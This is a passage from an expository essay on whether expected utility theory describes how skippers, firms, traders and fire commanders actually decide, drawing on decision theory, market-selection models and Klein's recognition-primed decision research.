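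Everyday observation doesn't help much either. The axioms are mostly about consistency between choices, so to test transitivity an observer needs to see the same person choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C. People seldom face all three choices outside an experiment. Psychologists can set up such choices, and the results often violate the axioms or even more basic principles. Starmer describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72 per cent chose it. When the same result was described to a second group as 400 people dying, 22 per cent did. University staff and practising physicians responded similarly.

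Starmer also notes that Friedman and Savage were in a difficult position. They could have argued that people's principles govern their choices through some mental process, but that would have relied on the psychology that the as-if method was supposed to make unnecessary. The same caution applies to experts. If a surgeon agrees that only probabilities and outcomes should matter, we still have to look at the operations to see whether the surgeon follows that standard.

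### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

Fitting choices that someone has already made doesn't show that a theory can predict new ones. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, give the example of cumulative prospect theory, a descendant of expected utility theory that measures outcomes as gains and losses and replaces probabilities with adjusted weights. When its five adjustable parameters were set to best fit 100 pairs of gambles, the theory matched the majority's choice in 99 per cent of them, but with the settings that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in an earlier study, it predicted only 75 per cent.

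A much simpler model, the priority heuristic, predicted 85 per cent with no parameters to tune. For gambles over gains, it works like this:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the best outcome on offer, choose the gamble whose worst outcome is better.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where the worst outcome is less likely.
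3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the better best outcome.
4. If the best outcomes are equal, choose the gamble where the best outcome is more likely.

The heuristic reproduces the choices in Allais's example that no utility function for money can fit. In the first choice, the worst outcomes, $2,400 and nothing, differ by far more than a tenth of $2,500, so the heuristic selects the sure $2,400. In the second, both options can pay nothing, with probabilities of 66 and 67 per cent. These probabilities are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic selects the option that could pay $2,500.

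Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that economists should find out how successful people actually decide, instead of adding terms to a utility function whenever it fails. In their account, theorists kept revising the formula without first showing that people weigh outcomes and add them up. Multiplying money by probability gave absurd results, so Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. People's choices in Allais's problems didn't fit expected utility, so prospect theory replaced the probabilities too.

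They also doubt that people will trade any good for any other. Standard utility functions imply that a large enough amount of one good makes up for losing some of another, so some quantity of ice cream would compensate someone for losing nearly all their time with their grandmother. House buyers often rule out any house that is too small without weighing its other features. This saves a lot of work, because fully comparing 20 houses on 10 features takes 10 × 20 × 19 / 2 = 1,900 pairwise trade-offs.

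Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, replies that the critics are doing the same thing as the economists they criticise. The inventors of the priority heuristic don't expect people to use it when one gamble has an expected value at least twice as high as the other. But to know when that is the case, people would have to calculate and compare the expected values, and most of us don't notice doing this. Moscati also cites experiments in which people paid attention to the intermediate outcomes that the heuristic ignores. He doesn't think it helps to say that people calculate unconsciously, because the only evidence for this would still be that the model predicts their choices.

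Moscati thinks a false account of how people decide can still be useful if it helps theorists to predict their choices and to reason about how a change in one part of the model would change behaviour.

Both sides seem partly right. The fall from 99 to 75 per cent shows that a close fit is weak evidence by itself, whatever we think of heuristics. Moscati's defence explains why people keep using models that nobody believes are literally true.

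### A utility function for any behaviour

We learn nothing from a fit if the observer may describe outcomes in any way they like. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct a fit for any agent. If we know what the agent would do after every possible history (the complete sequence of what it has observed and done), we can award it one point each time it does that and none when it does anything else. Its actual behaviour then earns the highest possible score.

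Under the recipe, the second skipper earns a point every morning for obeying the barometer. After a hundred mornings the skipper has 100 points, and anyone who departed from the rule even once has fewer. A skipper who sails only when the first passenger to arrive is wearing a hat also gets 100 points from a utility function built to fit that behaviour. So does the constantly twitching robot in Shah's example. The chance of a storm doesn't affect the score, because the act earns its point whatever the weather does afterwards. Nobody can use the function to predict what the skipper will do tomorrow without already knowing the skipper's rule.

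Shah argued that we can't conclude that a very intelligent AI system has goals merely because its behaviour fits some utility function. The same is true of people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because its axioms are mostly about lotteries. But if every act leads to a single known history, there are no lotteries, and the axioms require only that the agent's preferences among histories aren't circular. An observer who sees only which history the agent chose can always attribute preferences to the agent that meet this requirement and fit the choice.

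The theorem rules out more behaviour if outcomes are coarser than whole histories. Suppose the only outcomes are a calm trip, a trip in a storm and a day ashore, and the skipper likes a storm less than a calm trip. If the skipper believes a forecast of a 0.3 chance of a storm and sails, but stays ashore when the chance is 0.2, no utilities for those three outcomes can fit both choices. The observer could make the description fit by adding an outcome, perhaps "sailing in defiance of a gloomy forecast", and this skipper may really care about that. But each added outcome of this kind leaves fewer choices that could show the description to be wrong.

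Shah recognises that we can't simply ban history from outcomes. A snapshot of the world at one moment leaves out much that people care about. A skipper who promised last week to take a family out today cares about having kept the promise, and a list of who is aboard and how much money is in the till doesn't record that. So the observer has to decide which parts of history count, and should do so before looking at the choices.

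### Three pairs that fit the barometer rule

Even with the outcomes limited to three, many pairs of credences and utilities fit the second skipper, who stays in port whenever the barometer has fallen since dawn. As before, a calm trip is worth 10 and a day ashore 0. The table gives three of these pairs. Its last three columns show the expected utility of sailing, with the final column assuming a sturdier boat that cuts the loss from a storm by a third.

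| Pair | Storm credence after a fall | Storm credence otherwise | Value of a storm | Sailing after a fall | Sailing otherwise | After a fall, sturdier boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | −30 | −6 | +2 | −2 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/9 | −60 | −7.5 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | −30 | −2 | +6 | +1 |

With the old boat, following any of the three pairs leads to the same decisions as following the barometer. Pair B describes someone who thinks storms are fairly unlikely but dreads them, while pair A describes someone who expects more storms and minds them half as much. No logbook, however long, could show which description is right, because the entries would be the same under either one.

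With the sturdier boat, C goes out after a fall, while A and B still stay in. A storm in that boat is worth −20 to C, so C's expected utility from sailing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1.

A and B will still make the same choices if their losses from a storm change by the same proportion. We can see why by using odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, or two thirds. Sailing is better than staying in when the odds of a storm times the loss from one are less than 10, the value of a calm trip. After a fall, this product is 2/3 × 30 = 20 for A and 1/3 × 60 = 20 for B. On other mornings it is 1/4 × 30 = 7.5 for A and 1/8 × 60 = 7.5 for B. B's odds are always half of A's and B's loss is always double, so the products stay equal if we multiply both losses by the same number. Both will start sailing after a fall if a boat cuts the loss by more than half, and both will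 stop sailing altogether if the loss rises by more than a third.

To tell A from B, an observer needs another kind of evidence, such as a side bet like Savage's bet on the eggs. On a morning when the barometer has fallen, we let the skipper choose between two bets for the same prize. The first wins if there is a storm, and the second wins if a card drawn from ten, three of them red, is red. A, whose credence in a storm is 0.4, bets on the storm, and B bets on the card. The test works only if the prize is worth as much to the skipper in a storm as on a calm day.

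New information can also show which pair is right. Suppose the harbour office convinces the skipper that the true chance of a storm is 0.4 after a fall and 0.2 otherwise. If A is right, the skipper already believed this and carries on as usual. If B is right, sailing on a good morning is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the skipper never sails again. Anyone who plans to give the skipper better forecasts therefore needs to know which pair is right, even though the difference did not affect the skipper's earlier behaviour.

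### Apollo and the missing predictions

In a long written conversation about AI in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of evidence supports expected utility theory. Ngo wanted to know how far he should trust the theory. Yudkowsky said he sees expected utility wherever something plans by weighing possible paths into the future, whether or not it puts explicit numbers on outcomes. When Ngo mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people don't experience as a means to anything, Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that people have little insight into how their own minds are built.

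Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human beings for life on the savanna, yet they also went to the moon. He took this to show that something simple and coherent in the way people plan works far outside the conditions that produced it.

Ngo asked for predictions that the theory had got right, not for evidence about utility as an abstraction. Yudkowsky replied that few are striking, because common sense already tells us that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and do what they expect will lead to what they want. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by that prediction, he said, but they would be if they considered how many other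 things an animal might have enjoyed instead. Ngo argued that deep theories usually turn out to explain things that nobody had in mind when they proposed them, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. He added that clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that making predictions in advance is about the only reliable protection.

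Apollo is good evidence that skill is more than a stock of fixed responses to familiar situations. People with only those responses couldn't have planned a moon landing, so something in human planning does carry over to new problems. Apollo is much weaker evidence that people plan by maximising expected utility. Engineers could also have reached the moon by preparing for the worst case they took seriously, or by setting a safety limit for every part and then making the craft as light as those limits allowed. Both methods respond to what might happen and how bad it would be, but neither requires anyone to behave as if they were multiplying credences by utilities.

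Yudkowsky's commonsense predictions have the same weakness, since they follow from almost any theory in which beliefs and desires together lead to action. Expected utility theory makes a more specific claim about how the two combine. If the chance of a storm doubles and the loss from a storm halves, a skipper who maximises expected utility will make the same decision as before, while one who just pays some attention to both might not. Ngo was asking for this sort of prediction, although he wanted ones that had already succeeded.

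One of Yudkowsky's examples is more useful for studying skilled people. If someone wants money and a new regulation blocks the way they were making it, he expects them to look for a way round the regulation. Someone who was only following a routine might just stop. An observer could check for this difference in behaviour.

Ngo's objection shows that we should have less confidence in the theory than in one with a record of surprising successes. It doesn't show that the theory is false, or useless for describing a particular person. To describe a skipper usefully, expected utility has to predict that skipper's next choices better than the barometer rule does, even if it has never predicted anything startling about people in general.

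### Credences that the skipper would reject

Even an expected-utility model that predicts a person's behaviour well may assign them credences they don't hold. The AI safety researchers Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue that, even if an argument from sure losses succeeds, the credences that make sense of a decision afterwards may be unrelated to the beliefs the person consciously endorses.

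For example, suppose a third skipper puts the chance of a storm after a fall between 0.2 and 0.4, because the evidence doesn't justify a more exact figure. If sailing into a storm is worth −30, sailing is worth between +2 and −6. Staying in is worth 0, so neither option is better across the whole range. This skipper then compares the worst results in the range, −6 and 0, and stays in. On other mornings, the skipper puts the chance between 0.05 and 0.15. Sailing is then worth at least +4, so the skipper goes out.

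This skipper also keeps the barometer rule exactly, and an observer could fit the choices with a credence of 0.3 after a fall. But the skipper doesn't believe the chance is 0.3. We could see this by offering to trade a ticket that pays $100 if there is a storm. Someone with a credence of 0.3 would buy the ticket at any price below $30 and sell it at any price above $30, as long as the sums are small enough for utility to be roughly proportional to money. The third skipper, who is just as cautious about tickets as about storms, won't pay more than $20 or sell for less than $40. The fitted credence combines the skipper's uncertainty with a cautious rule for dealing with it, so it isn't simply what the skipper believes.

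Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that someone with imprecise credences can still avoid sure losses by following a rule like Petersen's. They also argue that a method's past success is a reason to trust it on a new problem only if we have some reason to think that whatever made it work before still applies. For example, a falling barometer may predict storms well in a skipper's home waters but poorly in another sea, and credences fitted to the skipper's choices at home don't show whether the skipper knows this.

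### How the description could fail

In notes for a talk on psychological probability, Savage wrote that in any context the theory "must stand or fall on its experimental test". He added that its psychological assumptions are naive enough that we must expect it to fail in many contexts. The theory can fail a test only if the observer gives up some freedom before the test begins.

The observer first has to list the outcomes that count and keep to that list, then estimate the skipper's credences and utilities from some choices and use them, unchanged, to predict others. Economists have done something like this with a manager who had to decide when to replace bus engines. The test is better if some of the estimates come from other sources, such as side bets for the credences and Ramsey's gambles for the utilities. It must also allow for error, as Suppes noted, and the observer should decide in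 advance how much.

The test has to use choices for which the barometer rule and the pairs of credences and utilities make different predictions. On ordinary mornings the rule and all three pairs predict the same choice, so even ten thousand correct predictions are no reason to prefer the credences and utilities to the rule.

A much safer boat would provide a real test. If it cuts the loss from a storm by 60 per cent, sailing after a fall is worth +1.2 to A, +1.5 to B and +3.4 to C, so all three go out. A skipper who knows the boat well and still stays in after every fall doesn't fit any of them. A fourth pair, with a storm credence of 0.8 after a fall, would keep the skipper ashore even with the new boat. But if the side bets have already put that credence at 0.4, the observer can't use this pair, and the barometer rule is the better description. If the skipper starts going out on those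 mornings instead, the barometer rule has failed, and the observer has used credences and utilities to predict something that wasn't in the logbook.

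## Whether competition leaves only maximisers

If competition has already driven out the skippers who choose badly, those who remain must choose about as well as a maximiser would, whatever they think they are doing. An observer would then hardly need to test them. Economists usually make this argument about firms, with profit in place of utility. A firm that maximises expected profit is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises in proportion to money.

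### Lucky travellers and borrowed rules

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, doubted that "maximise profit" tells a manager what to do. Suppose one plan has a higher average profit but could bring a large loss, while another is safer. Each offers a spread of possible profits, so neither is the maximum, and the manager can only prefer one spread to the other. Alchian suggested that economists look instead at what the market rewards. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning lay behind their actions. A firm doesn't need the highest possible profit, only to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

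He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call them far-sighted. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers start moving again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without supposing that any traveller has a plan.

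The same thing can happen in an industry. Suppose wages rise, and every owner truthfully tells an interviewer that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour for its capital, as the economist predicted, although the prediction is wrong about each individual firm.

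Even a very long run of success can be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs remain after a thousand years. So we can't judge the foresight of a century-old firm's managers from its age until we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

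Alchian thought that real managers mostly copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a conventional markup or a standard ratio in the accounts, rather than acting at random. Copying spares them a decision for which others might blame them. It also produces new methods by accident, because some imperfect copies turn out better than the original. But managers can't easily find the best policy by trial and error. They are like a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, managers can't even compare this year's result with last year's to see which policy was better.

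On this account, the survivors follow patterns of action that were better than their rivals', but the best pattern may never have been tried. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) describes how evolutionary economists and defenders of maximisation now both claim Alchian's paper as support. Both can cite it because Alchian insisted that the standard tools of economics still predict how an industry will respond to a tax or a wage rise, but denied that the people in it need to maximise anything.

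### What a firm has to pass on

Friedman made a stronger claim in the 1953 essay that contains his billiard player example. He wrote that whether a firm's behaviour comes from habit, chance or anything else, the firm prospers and expands when that behaviour happens to match informed maximisation, and loses resources when it doesn't. He concluded that natural selection largely justifies economists' assumption that firms maximise their expected returns.

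The economist Sidney Winter replied in 1964 that selection can work only on something that lasts. Suppose a baker picks a price at random each morning and today happens to pick the most profitable one. The baker earns more today, but tomorrow's price will be random again, so the good price doesn't spread. Selection favours a way of setting prices only if the firm keeps to it and uses the profits to do more of the same. Alchian's travellers meet this condition because each stays on one road. Friedman's "habit" also meets it, but his "chance" doesn't. The selection argument therefore works best for firms that follow fixed patterns of action.

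Winter and Richard Nelson later described a case in which Friedman's conclusion holds. Prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and profits pay for growth, so the firms that make the most profit come to dominate. But prices usually change as some firms grow and others shrink, and the rule that earns most at one price may not earn most at another. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that selection favours profit-maximising firms in their models, but that the market's long-run behaviour doesn't match the standard models in which every firm maximises profit from the start.

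Tjalling Koopmans, another economist, had a simpler objection. If selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should model selection itself. They would then see when it leads to maximisation.

### A bet that suits one kind of maximiser

Suppose people can bet repeatedly at even money, and each bet wins with probability 0.6. Someone who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything every time. Each round then multiplies expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about six times the original sum. But the bettor has money left only after winning all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. The large average comes from the few winners, who each have 1,024 times what they started with.

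Someone else follows a fixed rule of staking 20 per cent of their wealth each round. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. In ten rounds with the typical six wins and four losses, $100 becomes 100 × 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = $122, a gain of about 2 per cent a round.

No other fixed percentage makes typical wealth grow faster. A person who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth would also stake exactly 20 per cent, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication of wealth into addition. So the rule-follower bets as a maximiser of log utility would, without needing to have any utility function in mind.

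The table compares four bettors. Each follows a rule that maximises expected utility for some utility function, given a credence of exactly 0.6 in winning.

| Utility that fits the rule | Stake | Growth in expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth itself | 100% | 20% | none, because the first loss ends it | $0 |
| Square root of wealth | 38.5% | 7.7% | 0.1% | $111 |
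| Logarithm of wealth | 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| Minus one divided by wealth | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% | $455 |

The square-root bettor is coherent and knows the odds, but barely makes money in a typical run. If all four keep playing, the person who stakes 20 per cent will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money. So selection can favour a single betting pattern that needs no calculation and leave most maximisers far behind. None of them has made a mistake by their own standards; the person who stakes everything, for example, wanted the highest average and chose the policy that provides it.

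The result also depends on how many rounds have been played. If 1,000 people stake everything each time, about six of them still have money after ten rounds. Those six are far richer than anyone who staked 20 per cent each time, since even ten wins in a row would give that person only about six times the original sum. After thirty rounds, almost certainly none of the 1,000 would have any money left.

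### Which traders survive

Traders in a market set the odds for each other by trading. Suppose a price rises on 60 per cent of days and falls on the rest, and two traders bet all their wealth on each day's movement. The accurate trader always puts 60 per cent of her wealth on a rise and 40 per cent on a fall, while the optimist always puts 70 per cent and 30 per cent. They divide the combined stakes in proportion to what each has bet on the movement that happens.

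A rise multiplies the accurate trader's wealth, relative to the optimist's, by 60/70, and a fall multiplies it by 40/30. Her relative wealth falls on most days, but over ten typical days, with six rises and four falls, it changes by a factor of (6/7)⁶ × (4/3)⁴ = 1.25. After a hundred such days it has grown more than ninefold. The result depends on how much each trader stakes on each outcome, compared with how often that outcome happens.

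In 1992 Blume and Easley studied markets of this kind in which all traders reinvest the same share of their wealth. Selection favours traders who divide their bets in proportion to the true probabilities, as a log maximiser with accurate beliefs would. A trader who does this from habit survives just as well. A maximiser with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can fail to survive.

Alvaro Sandroni, in 2000, and Blume and Easley, in 2006, reached a different result by letting traders decide how much to save. They assumed that traders maximise discounted expected utility and can trade claims on every possible future event, and that the economy's total resources neither vanish nor grow without limit. If the traders are also equally patient, survival depends on the accuracy of their beliefs and no longer on their attitudes to risk. Traders arrange to be rich in the futures they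 think likelier than others do, and poor in the rest. Over time, events follow a path that traders with inaccurate beliefs thought much less likely than accurate traders did, so the inaccurate traders become poor under the trades they agreed to.

Patience can outweigh accuracy even here. Suppose the optimist values next period's utility at 0.98 of this period's, and the accurate trader at 0.95. The optimist gains about 3.1 per cent a round from his greater patience and loses about 2.3 per cent from his error about the price, so he eventually holds nearly everything. His chances may improve further if traders can't insure against some events. Blume and Easley showed that in such incomplete markets people with inaccurate beliefs can drive out those with accurate ones, because a mistaken belief may lead someone to save more.

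These results are weaker evidence that competition creates maximisers than they may seem, because Sandroni assumed from the start that every trader is one, as did Blume and Easley in 2006. Blume and Easley describe that work as showing how markets select among rational decision rules, favouring some preferences and beliefs over others. A theorem of this sort can show which maximisers will last, but it doesn't cover traders who aren't maximisers.

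### Firms that maximise and fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, used a model to examine Friedman's claim and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, an owner raises money, receives a randomly fluctuating income, and decides how much to pay out. The rest stays in the firm as a reserve, and the firm goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of all payouts, discounted at the rate of interest. They assume that every available way of running the business carries some risk and that returns diminish as the firm's capital grows.

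The owner who maximises profit pays out nothing while the firm's reserve is below a certain level, and everything above that level. Each extra dollar kept in the firm makes failure a little less likely, but above that level the added safety is worth less to the owner than the dollar. The reserve therefore never rises above the chosen level, and a run of losses long enough to exhaust it is certain to come eventually.

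Suppose a charter firm earns $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If the owner can't change these earnings, the best reserve in the model is about $84,000. A firm that starts with that sum and follows the profit-maximising policy lasts about 120 years on average, and has roughly a one in five chance of failing in its first 30 years.

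A second firm starts with the same reserve, pays out only $6,000 a year and lets the rest build up. Dutta and Radner give the chance that such a firm never fails as 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s), where m is average yearly earnings, w the yearly payout, y the starting reserve and s the variance of yearly earnings. In thousands of dollars, the exponent is −2 × 4 × 84/400 = −1.68, so the chance is about 81 per cent. If the firm paid out its full average earnings of $10,000 every year, it would be certain to fail eventually.

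The owner of the first firm is doing what a profit maximiser should. At the start, that firm's payouts are worth $200,000, while the cautious firm's are worth less than $120,000. Which firm is more successful depends on whether we care more about the owner's income or the survival of the business.

Friedman's supporters could reply that investors would refuse to finance the cautious firm. Dutta and Radner agree that this would happen if anyone could copy the most productive kind of firm instantly and without limit, because investors could then always find an owner who promised the maximum return. But if some firms are more productive than others, their owners can pay investors the market return and leave the remaining money in the business. If each new generation of firms includes both profit maximisers and cautious firms that can last forever, the cautious firms accumulate while the profit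 maximisers keep failing, so the profit maximisers' share of all surviving firms tends to zero.

This undermines the inference from survival to profit maximisation, but it doesn't rule out expected-utility maximisation in general. Dutta and Radner point out that the survivors may well be maximising something else. An owner who cared only about keeping the business alive would pay out nothing and choose the ventures with the best ratio of average earnings to variance. The model leaves out takeovers, which might discourage firms from piling up cash. Its conclusion also concerns a very long run, since with the charter firm's numbers, most profit-maximising owners would retire before their firms failed.

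### Markets that leave inconsistent people alone

Competition can also protect people from the consequences of inconsistency. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes someone who is convinced that an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. In a market with many sellers, he pays the same as everyone else, so the mistake costs him nothing. If he believes that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him far more.

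Money pumps work in much the same way. Laibson describes a consumer who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. She always gives later days half the weight of the present one. Today she therefore cares equally about tomorrow and the day after. By tomorrow she will care twice as much about that day as about the next, but she doesn't foresee the change. If she can deal with only one trader, he can exploit her in two steps:

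1. Today he offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units for the three days. She accepts, because the last two days are now equal.
2. Tomorrow he offers to replace the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 with 1.84 and 0.92. She accepts again, because she now wants more at once.

She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less for every day than she began with. If traders compete for her business, they have to offer better terms, and she then moves from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the next day back to 3, 2 and 1, without losing anything by changing her mind.

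Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this result. In their competitive economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if she is inconsistent over time and wrong about her own future behaviour. The absence of money pumps therefore doesn't show that people have standard preferences. The theorem assumes time-separable preferences, meaning that the utility of what someone consumes on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces this assumption with a different one. In an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that pumps become plausible when trading is costly, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

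The theorem is about preferences over time, so it doesn't show that every departure from expected utility can survive market competition. But it does answer part of the sure-loss argument. The dean who sold the same contracts over and over was a monopolist, and rival deans would have had to offer the candidate better terms.

But competition doesn't protect people from all bad results. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. Free trade at competitive prices again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has pumped her, but she would have been better off without the market by the standards she holds on each of the three days. Firms also don't always have a reason to correct their customers. Laibson describes a printer that cost $29.99 and would have used about $2,400 of ink in four years of normal use. A rival that explained this to buyers might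 not win them over, because a buyer who understands the trick can buy the cheap product from the first firm and avoid the expensive extras.

Sometimes other people's decisions make a population look as if it were maximising. In a model of retirement saving, Laibson and a colleague divide workers into people who plan rationally, people who accept whatever savings rate their employer sets, and people who spend all they can. The government provides a pension and employers choose sensible default rates. Average consumption then doesn't drop at retirement, just as it wouldn't if everyone planned rationally. An economist who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that everyone did, and would need individual accounts to see that many people had no savings of their own and many others were saving at exactly the default rate.

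### Ordinary firms and careers

Outside financial markets, few people can insure against the events that matter most to them. A skipper can't buy a contract that pays out if tourists lose interest in the coast, and a young surgeon can't sell shares in her future earnings. Sandroni's result requires complete markets and a very long run, so it applies to them only loosely. The part about accurate beliefs probably still holds for people who often make the same kind of bet, such as insurers and bookmakers, but it is much less relevant to someone who chooses an occupation once.

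Dutta and Radner's model is closer to the situation of a small firm. Income fluctuates, new money is hard to raise after a bad year, and the owner has to choose between a larger reserve and a larger income. A family business may have lasted for generations because its owners kept more money in the firm than a profit maximiser would. Laibson and Yariv's result applies to customers when many sellers compete for them. It is less reassuring for an employee with only one possible employer.

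Alchian's argument needs the weakest assumptions, and it fits most trades, provided that Winter's condition holds. Apprentices learn rules from people who are still in business, and firms copy the firms that have lasted. Selection is strongest where many people start, mistakes soon drive them out, and newcomers learn from those who remain. A fishing port or a street of restaurants may be like this. Medicine mostly isn't, because a doctor with slightly worse habits than a colleague seldom has to leave the profession.

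Where selection does work, it fits a pattern of behaviour to the conditions in which it took place. If the chance of winning the even-money bet falls from 0.6 to 0.55, a person who keeps staking 20 per cent stops making money in a typical run. Someone who maximises log utility and notices the change will switch at once to the new best stake, 10 per cent, while the rule-follower may take years to discover that anything is wrong. Similarly, a port may have inherited its barometer rule from skippers whose boats came home when others sank. That gives us some reason to think the rule suited the storms and boats of their day, but no reason to expect that their successors will know when a safer boat makes it worth going out.

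## How experts say they decide

A skipper who inherited the barometer rule may have no idea why it works, or may know exactly when to ignore it. We can't learn which from a logbook, but the skipper might be able to tell us. Psychologists and management researchers have interviewed experienced people about decisions they made at work, and have asked others to think aloud while solving a problem. Hardly any of these people describe weighing outcomes by their probabilities.

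### Fire commanders who saw no decisions

When the psychologist Gary Klein first interviewed a fire chief, the chief warned him that the interview would be short because "I don't make decisions". The chief said he just followed protocol, but admitted that nobody had written it down. The story comes from *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people using Klein's methods.

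Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) heard much the same from the 26 other officers they interviewed for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study funded by the US Army. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and none had less than 12. They described 32 incidents that had been unusual or hard to command: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

Interviews generally took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story, and the interviewers then arranged the events on a timeline. For each point where the officer could have acted differently, they asked what the officer had noticed and what other options there had been. The interviews produced 156 decision points. In most cases the commanders had considered only one option. The researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare only two, which they considered a radical hypothesis.

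| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of the decision points. Even then, they usually based their choice on a single consideration, such as safety or speed. One officer, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned down, chose a hand ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

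Officers made 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute, not counting the time they spent working out what was going on. Klein and colleagues came to think that working this out was often the most important part of the decision.

Of the 29 decisions made without simple recognition, 12 came from the pumping-station fire and 17 from incidents that experienced commanders were handling. ShadowBox Training is therefore wrong to say that most came from that fire, though it makes sense to count the fire separately because it was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen.

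### From cues to an order

Klein and colleagues summarised their findings in the recognition-primed decision model. It works roughly like this:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the age of the building, and recognises a familiar type of situation.
2. Recognising it tells the commander what to aim for and what to expect next.
3. If something unexpected happens, the commander reconsiders what type of situation it is.
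4. Otherwise, the usual action for that type of situation comes to mind first.
5. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying it out in this particular place.
6. If the imagined action works, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or turns to the next action that comes to mind.

One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was getting very hot, yet it was oddly quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest that he reacted because the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect together didn't fit what he expected from a fire.

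Mental simulation allows a commander to do something new. At one car crash, the doors wouldn't open and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool. The commander saw that the roof supports had snapped. He pictured pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including how his crew would turn the driver and support his back. He ran through it at least twice and found no problem, so he gave the order, and the rescue worked.

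In another rescue, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the supports of a sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the usual harness, but it fastened at the front, and turning her over would have endangered everyone. A rescue strap had the same problem. He looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough. Then he remembered the belts firefighters wear on ladders, which buckle from behind. This took him less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

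The belt was too big and the woman slipped out of it, but she fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer consider rope a main rescue tool.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this kind of search satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Klein and colleagues say it can work because an experienced person's first idea is usually a good one. Satisficing doesn't necessarily conflict with maximising expected utility, because looking for a better option takes time, and the commander on the overpass had very little. But the result of satisficing depends on which options come to mind and in what order. Savage had no general criteria for choosing which options to consider, and his theory can't explain why the commander overlooked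 the rope.

### Executives and probability estimates

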